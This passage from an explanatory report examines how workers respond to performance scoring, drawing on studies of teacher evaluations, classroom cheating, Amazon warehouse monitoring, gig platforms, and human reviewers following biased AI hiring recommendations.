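For most teachers, three-quarters of the score came from classroom observations. A principal or other administrator typically made three visits, and an expert from outside the school made two. Only the first visit was announced in advance. The rest of the score came from learning goals for the class, contributions to the school community and the school's overall test results. Only reading and mathematics teachers in grades 4 to 8 had a value-added estimate based on their own pupils' tests, and it made up half of their score. IMPACT covered much more of a teacher's job than a test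 score would, which should limit the neglect of unmeasured work that the multitask model predicts.

#### Why a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead

An employer can't measure the effect of a warning by checking whether the people it warned improved. In the invented call centre, the 67 flagged agents score 55.6 on average, but their average true level is about 61. Their scores would probably rise by almost 6 points in the next quarter even if nobody warned them, because much of their bad luck wouldn't recur, and a manager who had warned them might well attribute that rise to the warning.

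Dee and Wyckoff avoided this by concentrating on the cut-off at 250. A teacher with 249 and a teacher with 251 have probably had similar luck and do similar work, but only the one with 249 faces dismissal. This method is called a *regression discontinuity design*, and it estimates an equation of roughly this form:

next year's result = *jump* × (1 if the score is below 250, otherwise 0) + trend in this year's score + teacher's and school's characteristics + error

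Teachers with higher scores tend to do better the next year as well, and the trend accounts for this. The jump is any sudden difference at the cut-off beyond this trend, and it estimates the effect of the threat.

#### More departures and higher scores

The first year's ratings had no clear effect on departures or performance, but the second year's did. About 20% of teachers rated just above the cut-off left the district's schools before the following year. A rating just below the cut-off raised that share by 11 to 13 percentage points, even though these teachers could have stayed and tried again.

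Teachers who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the next year than they would have without the threat. The standard deviation of teachers' scores was about 46 points, so the gain was 0.27 of a standard deviation, enough to move a teacher from about the 10th percentile to the 15th. It was also about half the 24 points that new teachers in Washington typically gained over their first three years.

The timing suggests that teachers responded to the threat of dismissal only once they believed it. The district first dismissed teachers for two consecutive "minimally effective" ratings in the summer of 2011. Getting a rating changed had also become much harder. Of the 436 teachers whom IMPACT initially rated minimally effective in its first year, 85 appealed successfully, compared with 3 of 303 in its second.

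The prospect of a permanent pay rise had a similar effect at the upper cut-off, where teachers who scored just above 350 gained 10.9 points. This estimate is less secure, because it became smaller and statistically insignificant when Dee and Wyckoff looked only at teachers close to the cut-off.

#### How much of the gain was real

Dee and Wyckoff found little sign that principals gave higher marks to teachers they wanted to keep. Marks from the visiting experts rose about as much as marks from the school's own administrators, although the separate estimates were imprecise. Value-added scores, which principals can't adjust, also rose for the teachers who had them.

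Cheating on the pupils' tests, which Washington's newspapers had covered at length, does not appear to explain the results. Fewer than a fifth of the teachers in the analysis had scores based on their own pupils' tests, and leaving them out didn't change the results. Independent security firms identified serious violations in no more than a dozen classrooms a year, and removing those teachers made no practical difference either.

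Selection is harder to dismiss, because if the extra teachers who left were those who would have done worst, the average score of those who stayed would be higher even if nobody had improved. Suppose 80% of teachers would have stayed without the threat and 69% stayed with it, and scores follow a bell curve with the district's standard deviation of 46. If the missing 11% were the teachers who would have scored lowest, their departure alone would raise the average by almost 12 points, nearly the whole gain.

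Departures never sort teachers that neatly, and teachers near the cut-off probably vary less than teachers across the district. Dee and Wyckoff also doubt that teachers could predict their own future scores so well. Selection is therefore more likely to explain some of the gain than all of it. Dee and Wyckoff add that the distinction hardly matters for policy, since pupils get better teachers either way. It does matter to anyone who wants to know whether fear of dismissal makes a given person teach better.

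The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), which reviews education research for the US government, concluded that the study didn't meet its standards. The paper didn't include enough information to check whether departures had made the groups on either side of the cut-off incomparable. This doesn't mean the findings were wrong. Dee and Wyckoff later published the research as *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015) in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*. In a follow-up on a redesigned version of IMPACT, Dee, James and Wyckoff (2021) cite further research that found initial gains in pupils' achievement.

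#### Would the same threat work elsewhere?

Besides threatening to dismiss weak teachers, Washington provided coaches to help teachers meet the standards and gave them large pay rises under a new contract. The city could also attract good replacements. Teachers who left at the end of 2010–11 had an average score of 255, while those hired for the next year averaged 281. A call centre that copied the dismissals but not the coaching or the pay might replace its weak agents with equally weak ones.

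Financial incentives alone have mostly failed to improve results in American schools. Dee and Wyckoff describe a three-year trial in Nashville that offered randomly chosen mathematics teachers up to $15,000 if their pupils met test targets. It had no detectable effect on pupils' results or on how teachers taught. Trials of smaller bonuses in New York City and Texas didn't raise results either. Results did improve substantially in a trial near Chicago when the researchers presented the money as something teachers could lose, but ordinary bonuses there had no effect.

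A threat isn't always necessary, either. In Cincinnati, Taylor and Tyler found that a rigorous evaluation with mostly informal consequences raised pupils' achievement by about 10% of a standard deviation. This figure isn't comparable to IMPACT's 0.27, which measures differences between teachers' ratings. But the result suggests that part of the benefit of a good rating system may come from telling people how they are doing, which an employer could do without dismissing anyone.

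### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

A test-based score can also rise because someone changes the answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for this in Chicago's public schools, where pupils took a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics every year. Using each pupil's answer to each question from 1993 to 2000, they estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated in about 200 classrooms a year, or 4% to 5% of those they studied.

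School staff had considerable opportunity to cheat. Before sending the answer sheets to the district, they could "clean" them by erasing stray pencil marks and darkening faint ones, and correcting some answers would have taken only a little longer. Staff could also have read out answers or taught the questions in advance. The data don't distinguish between these methods.

#### Two signs of cheating

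Changing a pupil's answers raises her score without teaching her anything, so the gain should disappear the following year. In the version published in 2003, Jacob and Levitt rank each class's gains against those of other classes and combine the ranks:

fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

Ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest. A class ranked in the middle both years scores 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next scores about 1.8. Such a high score may result from cheating, a very good teacher followed by a bad one, or luck.

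The second sign is an unlikely pattern of answers. Someone changing answers in a hurry may alter the same run of questions for many pupils, leaving half the class with identical answers to consecutive questions. Jacob and Levitt searched each classroom for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also checked whether pupils' answers were too alike overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in certain questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

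Neither suspicious answers nor wild fluctuations in scores prove cheating on their own. The two were only weakly related in most classrooms, but wild fluctuations suddenly became much more common among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Suppose the usual pattern predicts that 4 of the 50 most suspicious classrooms will also have wild fluctuations, and 16 do. The extra 12 are the estimated number of classrooms where teachers cheated. The estimate doesn't identify which 12 of the 16 teachers cheated, so punishing all 16 would probably mean punishing some innocent people.

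#### Checking the estimate

The cut-off for treating results as suspicious is partly arbitrary. Jacob and Levitt tried nine combinations of cut-offs, and their estimates of how common cheating was ranged from 3.4% to 5.6%. They also tested the method on imaginary classrooms of shuffled real pupils, where no teacher could have cheated, and found no cheating.

*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the most persuasive check, a retest. In spring 2002 the district retested more than 100 classrooms that the researchers had selected with their method, under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering. Scores dropped sharply in the classrooms they suspected. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains.

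The true rate of cheating was probably higher than 5%. Jacob and Levitt altered answer sheets themselves to test their detection method. It missed 96% of cases in which they changed three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, and more than 40% of cases in which they changed six answers for half the class. The method also doesn't cover subtler help, such as giving pupils extra time. These misses are a reason for caution about the small number of violations investigators found in Washington, although those investigators used different methods.

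#### Higher stakes, more cheating

In 1996 Chicago's new school leaders put schools with low reading test scores on probation, where they faced a possible overhaul, and required pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score to move up. Cheating then rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils. As models of strategic classification would predict, it didn't rise in classrooms with average or strong pupils, who were in less danger of missing the minimum.

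Chicago's school district had not overhauled any elementary school by the time Jacob and Levitt wrote, but the possibility of an overhaul may have been enough to change what teachers did. In Washington, by contrast, teachers changed little until the district began dismissing people for repeated low ratings. Some Chicago teachers may instead have cheated to spare a child from repeating a year, since the rule on moving up to the next grade was a real threat to pupils.

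Cheating was less common where one classroom held two grades taking different tests, because cheating there took more effort, and where many pupils' scores didn't count towards the official results.

Call-centre workers respond to the chance of being caught. Almog and colleagues cite a 2002 field experiment in call centres by Nagin, Rebitzer and two co-authors, whose findings fitted a model of "rational cheaters", people who cheat more when they expect less monitoring. Chicago's figures can't be applied to call centres, though, because the software records the conversation and an agent can't edit it afterwards.

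### Scoring people on their use of AI

An employer can also rate employees on their use of AI itself, as the Meta employees who sued over layoffs allege the company did. A usage score counts activity and is unusually easy to raise. An agent could ask a chatbot to summarise every call she finishes and never read the summaries. This would raise her score but make her customers wait slightly longer.

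If the company asked people about their AI use instead, the answers might depend on how it asked. After the caption experiment, Almog and colleagues asked all 208 participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 said yes. They then offered a dollar to anyone who correctly guessed whether detection software would attribute any of their captions to ChatGPT, and 29 people guessed that it would. That guess isn't quite an admission of AI use. Three of the original 13 also changed their answer to no, and only half of the 26 people who had pasted text into at least 18 captions said yes.

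These participants knew that admitting to AI use wouldn't reduce their pay, yet many who pasted heavily didn't expect to be detected or didn't say so. Employees whose ratings rose with AI use would instead have an incentive to exaggerate it. A count would also treat very different uses as the same. One participant asked ChatGPT only what a white umbrella in a picture was for, while someone else could have had it write all 20 captions.

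### Telling the responses apart

Suppose the invented call centre warns its 67 flagged agents instead of dismissing them, and the company's average score then rises by 1.6 points. If the warning worked as it did in Washington, about 7 more of the 67 would resign, and the other 60 would score 2.7 points higher than without the warning. Together these changes would raise the average by only about 0.3 points, because so few agents were flagged. Most of the rise would have to come from agents who were not warned.

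The possible responses would leave different traces:

| Response | Evidence from research | Likely trace in the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| More effort | Washington teachers under threat got higher ratings, and their pupils' test results improved | Scores rise and fewer customers call back |
| Shifted effort | People wrote longer captions for ChatGPT, but worse ones for their length | Scores rise while repeat calls stay level or increase |
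| Changed self-presentation | Applicants described themselves as more analytical to an AI | Self-reviews change as soon as the company announces an AI assessor, but the calls don't |
| Cheating | Suspected Chicago classrooms lost their gains on a retest | Sudden gains disappear when someone checks the work independently |
| Departure | Washington teachers just below the cut-off were more likely to leave | The average rises even though the remaining agents' scores don't |

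In a single week, the same agent might respond to the score by taking better notes, no longer checking refunds and adding a few sympathetic phrases. Her score would combine the effects of all three. Tracking repeat calls could help the company separate these effects, but only if it kept that measure out of the score, because agents can game it too.

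## What constant scoring does to health, safety and independence at work

Tracking repeat calls helps a company see how a scoring system affects customers, but not how it affects agents, who can raise their scores and keep their jobs but still go home exhausted. In surveys that the OECD summarised, many workers said AI-related data collection increased the pressure on them.

### Why a good worker may still be afraid

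Suppose an agent in the invented call centre has a true level of 65, five points above the cut-off. Luck has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points in a single quarter, so she has about an 18% chance of scoring below 60. If each quarter's luck is independent, she has a 55% chance of at least one flag in a year. For an agent with a true level of 75, the chance over a year is only about 1%. But neither knows her true level, so the second may worry almost as much as the first. If the company doesn't explain its flags, an agent who gets one can't tell whether she did something wrong or was just unlucky.

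Comparison with colleagues makes the risk harder to control. If a company disciplines the slowest 5% of workers each week, someone whose pace hasn't changed can fall into that group because others sped up. If luck alone decided who was slowest, about 92% of workers would be in the bottom 5% at least once in 50 weeks. If lasting differences between workers decided it, the same few people would be there every week. The experiment with coaching dashboards suggested that comparison may not even help people improve.

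Workers who don't know what they are scored on have to be careful about everything that might count. Some British call-centre staff, for example, suspected that the software was grading their accents.

Scoring can also reduce autonomy, which *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) defines as employees' discretion over how, when and which tasks they perform. This can happen without any formal rule. A call-centre agent may be free to take two minutes to recover from an abusive caller, but if the company counts calls per hour, the break lowers her score.

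### Rate, takt time and idle time at Amazon

Amazon employs more than 740,000 people in over 1,000 American warehouses. The US Senate's committee on health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) spent 18 months investigating how many of them get hurt and why. Its report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), draws on 135 interviews and more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers. The majority's staff wrote it under Senator Bernie Sanders, a longstanding critic of the company, and workers with a grievance were probably more likely to come forward. But it also quotes Amazon's internal documents.

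The report describes three main measures for people at computerised workstations:

| Measure | What it counts | Examples from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Tasks completed per hour | Targets of up to 350 items for people who put stock away and 450 for people who pick it |
| Takt time | Average seconds between scans | A target of 13 seconds for one worker and 7 for another |
| Unknown idle time | Time logged off without a valid reason, once it reaches 30 minutes, or time logged on but inactive | A written warning for 34 minutes |

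People who seal small packages with a machine reported the highest target, 600 an hour. That is one package every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

The takt-time average includes pauses to stretch, go to the toilet or deal with a broken machine. If the target is 13 seconds per item, a ten-minute trip to the toilet puts a worker about 46 items behind. She could catch up over a nine-hour day by working 2% faster, but to catch up within the next hour she would have to cut her time per item from 13 seconds to about 11.

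Idle time can get a worker into trouble even if she catches up. One worker had 48 minutes of idle time in a morning and explained that he had gone to the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back in the million-square-foot warehouse, and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

The targets also leave little room for judgement. A former packer near St Louis had a card that set the seconds allowed for each step of her job, 37 in total. She told the Committee that the total was the same whether the box held one item or 30.

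#### From the numbers to a warning

Each week Amazon compares people who do the same work in the same building, and may discipline the slowest 5%. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon told the Committee that this is very rare. In 2020 the company singled out only those in the slowest 5% who also worked at half the expected rate or less. If that condition still applies, far fewer than 5% of workers are at risk in a typical week. But many workers may not know about the condition, so they may be responding to a higher risk than they actually face.

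One packer received a message that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and ranked 8th out of 63. In some buildings, everyone's rate is displayed in a common area. Junior managers told the Committee that they had to speak to the slowest people on every shift. In other buildings, workers can't see their rate while they work, and one worker described an "existential dread" about not knowing it.

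A manager may ask about idle time days or weeks after it happened, when the worker has forgotten the details, so some workers keep their own records with a watch or notebook. An internal Amazon report from October 2020 linked discipline over speed and quality to workers' stress and fear of losing their jobs.

In its reply, Amazon says that its expectations reflect what the team at each site achieves in a given week, so it asks only for what the vast majority of workers already do. It adds that people in its fulfilment centres can check their own performance at any time. Most people can meet such a target, but a pace they can keep up for a week may still injure some of them over several years.

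### Pace and injuries

The injuries at issue are mostly *musculoskeletal disorders*, which affect muscles, joints, tendons and discs. The risk depends on posture, force, repetition and how long the work lasts. A score for speed increases repetition directly. It can also worsen posture, because safe methods are often slower. Workers told the Committee that, to keep up, they skipped ladders or lifted heavy items without asking for help. In terms of the multitask model, workers neglect safety, which is unmeasured, because the company measures speed.

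The Senate HELP Committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023. In each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to get hurt as workers in other companies' warehouses. Amazon says its warehouses should be compared with others that have more than 1,000 employees, and that its smaller delivery buildings had an injury rate of 6.3 in 2023, against an average of 9.7 for couriers. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scoring, because companies also differ in their equipment, goods and how carefully they record injuries.

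Amazon mainly argues that it has delivered faster while injuries have fallen. From 2019 to 2023, its recordable injury rate fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that made people miss at least a day of work fell by 75%. If those records are accurate, which the Committee doubts, that is a real improvement. But Amazon also says that faster delivery comes from storing goods closer to customers, not from pushing people harder. If so, the drop in injuries is weak evidence about what happens when people work faster.

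#### Amazon's own research

In 2021, an Amazon team called Project Elderwand estimated that workers who pick items off shelves could make 1,940 movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. If each pick counts as one movement, that is about 216 picks an hour over nine working hours. Pickers who told the Senate committee their targets gave figures of 350 to 450 an hour.

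Amazon never adopted the limit. The Committee says the company worried about the effect on customers, while Amazon describes Elderwand as a trial of forced breaks that didn't work. But if the breaks didn't slow people down, the trial couldn't show whether making fewer movements would have protected their backs.

Another team, Project Soteria, came closer to testing the effect of scoring itself. When the pandemic began in March 2020, Amazon stopped disciplining people for being slow and gave them more time off. Soteria found that both changes lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused because they feared lower productivity and late deliveries, then told the team to look for ways to raise productivity without increasing injuries. Two years later Soteria again found a link between speed and injuries, and Amazon rejected the team's proposal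 to slow the work down.

Amazon says that its economists found Soteria's methods flawed. A second internal team suggested that workers' own "frailty" caused the injuries. Neither team was independent, but Amazon had no financial reason to want Soteria's conclusion. The pandemic also complicated the test, because orders surged and managers wrote up more people for behaviour, attendance and safety while speed discipline was suspended. Workers may therefore have felt less relief than the official pause suggests.

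Amazon also won a case in Washington State, where the labour department had accused it of wilfully exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, including evidence on Soteria's flaws, a judge ruled that the department hadn't proved that the pace was hazardous. The decision survived an appeal. It counts against the Committee's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

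### What workers and managers do to the record

For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers through three online communities and interviews with 16 people at 16 sites. In the online discussions, the target for new pickers was a little over 200 items an hour, close to Elderwand's limit, and the peak-season target was 420.

Nearly all the interviewees said that the tracking system often failed to record their work accurately. A scanner might log a worker out without warning, or a conveyor might stop and leave the worker with nothing to scan. The worker then had to explain the gap to a manager, who decided whether to clear it. The system once recorded an hour of one woman's work as a break. Her manager believed her, which she put down to their good relationship. A manager's favour still mattered when the software made a mistake,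 although supporters of automated scoring hope that it will reduce favouritism.

Managers are also judged by numbers. One interviewee said that managers can edit a worker's activity record, and that some hide hours to improve their own throughput, which is the volume handled divided by the hours worked. If a team handles 10,000 items in 100 hours, hiding 10 of those hours raises its throughput from 100 to about 111. This is one worker's account, and Cheon and Erickson interviewed no managers, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. But if it is true, the hours that a worker relies on to defend herself may be wrong because a manager changed them.

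Workers have their own tricks. One printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them while standing still, which saved her a lot of walking. Another scanned the same book and shelf ten times, then put all ten copies away together. Neighbours sometimes stowed an item for each other so that a toilet break didn't register as idle time.

Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where trying to beat the quota made dull work more bearable and also increased the company's output. The tricks give workers back a little rest and control, but they may also make life harder for others. If Amazon bases its expectations on what a team records, every fast but fake scan could raise the target for a colleague who doesn't know the trick.

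### Gig workers in India

*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) studied whether supportive management still works when an algorithm does much of the managing. In a survey, 464 food-delivery, ride-hailing and parcel workers in Indian cities rated their platform's training, pay and other personnel practices, how closely its algorithm monitored and constrained them, and their own performance and wellbeing. They also answered questions about their *relational psychological contract*, the belief that they and the platform owe each other long-term loyalty and support.

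The researchers expected good personnel practices to strengthen that belief, and the belief to improve performance. They used this equation for the second step:

performance = *θ*(*W*) × contract + *g*(*X*, *W*) + error

Here *W* is the level of algorithmic control, and *X* stands for background facts such as age, experience and platform. Machine learning estimates what the background facts and the level of control would predict, and the researchers then look for a relationship in what those predictions don't explain. Multiplying *θ*(*W*) by the effect of personnel practices on the contract gives the *indirect effect* of those practices on performance.

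This indirect effect was U-shaped. It was 0.088 for the quarter of workers under the least control, 0.041 for the middle half and 0.092 for the quarter under the most. The corresponding effect on wellbeing was positive and roughly the same at every level of control.

The U-shape describes how strongly good personnel practices were associated with performance, so it isn't evidence that strict algorithmic control itself improves performance or does no harm to wellbeing. A worker under strict control could be miserable even if proper training and pay from the platform made her less so.

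Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that moderate control is a "murky middle" in which workers face constraints but can't understand the rules, and that strict control works better when the rules are clear. This explanation remains untested, because the survey mainly measured how intense the control was, not how clear the rules were. The result also depends on the method, since a simpler linear version showed no U-shape. The researchers see this as a reason to use flexible models, though a sceptic might treat the result with caution.

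Everyone also answered only once, so the survey can't establish what caused what. Workers who do well may get better treatment and come to trust the platform, and cheerful people may rate everything highly, including themselves. The researchers calculate that a hidden factor would make the average indirect effect on performance statistically insignificant only if it explained at least 14% of the remaining variation in both the contract and performance. The strongest factor they measured, the worker's platform, explained only 8% of the variation in performance. That makes a single hidden cause less likely, but it doesn't rule out reverse causation.

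### Where scoring may help

In *AI-Powered Performance Feedback*, Tsai cites a case study of an electronics manufacturer whose dashboards tracked output and defects. Some employees valued the more precise targets and said problems got fixed faster, while others felt under constant pressure and feared being treated as mere numbers.

Tsai gives the example of a health-technology start-up that used a language model to summarise comments from each employee's colleagues and kept this feedback separate from pay. Over three rounds more people took part, and many said the summaries revealed patterns they hadn't noticed, such as repeated praise for mentoring, but some worried that the company might later use the comments for discipline. Tsai contrasts this with call centres where workers under constant monitoring reported high stress and anxiety. These are illustrative cases with no control group,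 and the start-up's chart of staff turnover uses schematic values, so they are weak evidence that separating feedback from pay explains the different outcomes. They are consistent with the result from Cincinnati, where evaluating teachers helped even without high stakes.

### Separating the score from the rest of the job

Many of the jobs with the strictest scoring are also physically hard, badly paid or insecure. Finance workers and call-centre agents rarely lift anything heavy, yet many of them report pressure from monitoring, so scoring can probably cause mental strain without hard physical work. In warehouses, heavy boxes and badly designed workstations would still put workers' backs at risk if scoring were abolished. In 2022 Amazon redesigned the workstations for one job in some warehouses and expected this alone to reduce risk factors for back injuries by up to 53%.

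Low pay and insecure contracts make a bad score more frightening. A warning that terrifies a worker who would miss next month's rent if she lost her job may not worry a colleague with savings and another job offer. A delivery rider may also fear losing her account overnight. Even if surveys of such workers describe their stress accurately, the results could therefore overstate how much the same scores would trouble a well-paid employee with a permanent contract.

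A company with many similar warehouses could separate these causes by choosing some sites at random and no longer disciplining people there for being slow, while keeping pay, contracts, equipment and workload the same everywhere. If people at those sites slowed down and injuries fell, pace would be a likely reason. If injuries fell although people worked just as fast, fear of discipline may have been causing harm in another way, such as by making people skip the ladder.

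## What human reviewers do when a machine gives them a score

An agent who fears that an unlucky quarter will get her flagged might worry less if she knew a person would check the flag before anyone acted on it. Employers often promise such a check, but it protects her only if the reviewer can tell a wrong flag from a right one.

### What a reviewer has to do to add value

In the invented call centre, about 41 of the flags are wrong, because the agents' true level is 60 or above, and about 25 are right. If a reviewer approves them all, 62% of the dismissals are mistakes. If a more careful reviewer overturns half of the wrong flags and a tenth of the right ones, about 21 wrong flags and 23 right ones remain, so just under half of the dismissals are mistakes.

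She achieves this by overturning wrong flags *more often* than right ones. If she tossed a coin for each flag, she would spare just as many good agents, but the remaining flags would be as unreliable as before:

| What happens to the flags | Wrong flags left | Right flags left | Share of dismissals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves everything | 41 | 25 | 62% |
| The reviewer tosses a coin for each flag | 21 | 13 | 62% |
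| The reviewer overturns half of the wrong flags and a tenth of the right ones | 21 | 23 | Just under half |
| Nobody reviews the flags, but the company lowers the cut-off to 57.8 | 22 | 21 | Just over half |

The last row weakens the case for paying for human review. Flags just below the cut-off are the most likely to be wrong, so the company could remove many mistakes by lowering the cut-off about two points, without learning anything new about the agents. The careful reviewer does only slightly better, and to do much better she would need information that the score doesn't include.

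She also sees only the agents the software flagged. About 11 others are truly below 60 but scored above it, and she will not find them by reviewing the flagged agents more carefully.

### How closely people follow biased advice

Researchers can test reviewers by giving them advice with a known bias and seeing whether they resist it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues did this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked just over 500 members of the public in Germany and Italy to do timed sums and to play a game in which they could repay or keep a loan. They then trained models to predict who would do well, using age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out. The generic models strongly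 favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. 460 of them chose without a model's help, 474 saw a fair model's grades and 477 saw a generic model's. All earned more if the person they chose had done well. The researchers warned those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

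Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic models as often as the fair ones, though they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the problem *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

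The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals who chose without a model somewhat favoured women. Those with a fair model showed no such preference, and those with a generic model favoured men. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either kind of model. Because they didn't, they earned no more than the people who had no model. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

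People followed the machine much more closely in an experiment on screening CVs. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave online participants in the United States four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, and the researchers had checked that they were about equally good. Two of the four were white, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The fifth CV came from a different occupation, to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

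The analysis, led from the University of Washington, covers 528 participants and 1,526 decisions. It leaves out the 15% of all decisions in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, along with some from an early round in which the software gave the wrong mix of recommendations. For well-paid jobs, participants' choices tracked the simulated AI's almost exactly unless its bias was total:

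| Simulated recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by taking the AI's suggestion, and a sensible person with four minutes might well use it to break a tie. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a recommendation can settle a close case, but much weaker evidence that people would accept a clearly worse candidate, because the AI never recommended the unqualified one. The finding is still relevant to the call centre, where many of the flags are close cases.

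Being sceptical of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. Participants who said the recommendations hadn't mattered to them barely changed their choices when the AI's extreme bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but changed them by 49.3% on average when it went against those stereotypes. So a manager may sincerely believe she ignores the score and still be influenced by it.

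### Where review narrowed the gap

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports more encouraging results, from recruiters doing their ordinary work. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software offered the recruiter a list of 100 candidates. The recruiter could examine the list before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs, or skip it and go straight to the search.

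Their measure of fairness is a ratio:

parity ratio = share of available women contacted ÷ share of available men contacted

A ratio of 1 means that recruiters were equally likely to contact women and men. At 0.7, they would contact 70 women for every 100 men if the database held equal numbers of each.

| Group of candidates | Average parity ratio |
|---|---|
| The top of the software's list, if recruiters had contacted everyone there | 0.70 |
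| People contacted from the list after a recruiter reviewed it | 0.79 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| People those same recruiters found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

For the vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio at the top of the list was 0.71. Their review raised it to 0.79, closing a little over a quarter of the gap to parity. Most of the remaining improvement came from the recruiters' own searches. A company that only let people approve or reject names on the list would have lost the improvement from those searches.

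Results were fairer when recruiters paid candidates closer attention. When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.73 among candidates whose summaries they saw, 0.78 among those whose details they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Fairer lists also seemed to suit candidates at least as well as less fair ones, since candidates were, if anything, very slightly more likely to respond positively when the ratio was higher.

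The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, so it doesn't prove that anyone discriminated. A month with many vacancies for electricians could lower it even if recruiters treated every qualified person alike. But the mix of vacancies can't explain the whole imbalance, because men were also over-represented in about 85% of job categories when Kaya and Bogers compared only CVs in the same category. Among electricians, for instance, the ratio was 0.59.

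It is also unclear how much of the difference came from combining software with human judgement. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so they may have used it more where a balanced selection was easier. The software's own ratio was slightly higher for vacancies where recruiters used the list than for all vacancies, which fits that explanation but accounts for only a small part of the difference.

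### Why the results differ

The reviewers had different amounts of information. Danish recruiters could read a candidate's full details and look for people the software had missed. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the professionals only the details that the models could use, so the professionals could disagree with a model only by weighing the same facts differently. Wilson and colleagues gave participants CVs to read but removed the differences in quality that might have given them a reason to disagree.

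Reviewers also differed in what they knew about people's backgrounds. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, which makes it harder for them to act on a preference for men. Reviewers in the European experiment could see gender and nationality, and those in the American one read CVs that signalled race through names and membership of student associations. Hiding these details may explain part of the Danish improvement, since the software had probably learned from choices that recruiters made when they could still see names and photos.

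The European professionals may have resisted the advice because they had just stated their own preferences and saw a separate grade for each of the applicant's characteristics, which gave them several things to disagree with. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw only whether the AI recommended someone, and they were paid a flat $8.65, while the professionals' earnings depended on their choices. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so these explanations are guesses.

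A reviewer can reject many of the machine's suggestions and still be biased in the same direction as the machine, as the professionals were. The 55% measures how often they followed the advice by picking the applicant with the higher grade, while the Danish ratio measures bias in who was contacted.

### When overruling makes decisions worse

A company shouldn't simply want its reviewers to disagree with scores more often. Older evidence comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015 working paper; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), which covers 15 firms that hired for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

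Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer. This matters because half of those who leave the job do so within 99 days, and the first few weeks are paid training. Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers who overruled the test knew something it didn't measure.

A manager makes an *exception* each time they hire someone over an applicant with a better colour. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants, ranked from best to worst, compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Hiring the yellow applicant over the three remaining greens makes three exceptions. The most possible is 19, if the manager hires both reds and a yellow. The exception rate is the actual number divided by the maximum, which here is 3/19, or about 16%. The average in the 15 firms was 22%.

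To interpret these rates, Hoffman and colleagues assume that a manager values an applicant at

(1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *b*

where *a* is what the applicant is worth to the firm and *b* is the manager's personal liking for the applicant, or a mistaken impression. The weight *k* runs from 0 for an unbiased manager to 1 for one who ignores the firm's interests altogether. Managers can't observe *a* directly, but an interview gives them a hint of it. If *k* is zero, they make exceptions only when the interview reveals something the test missed, so more exceptions should mean better hires. If managers who make more exceptions get worse hires, bias or error must be playing a part.

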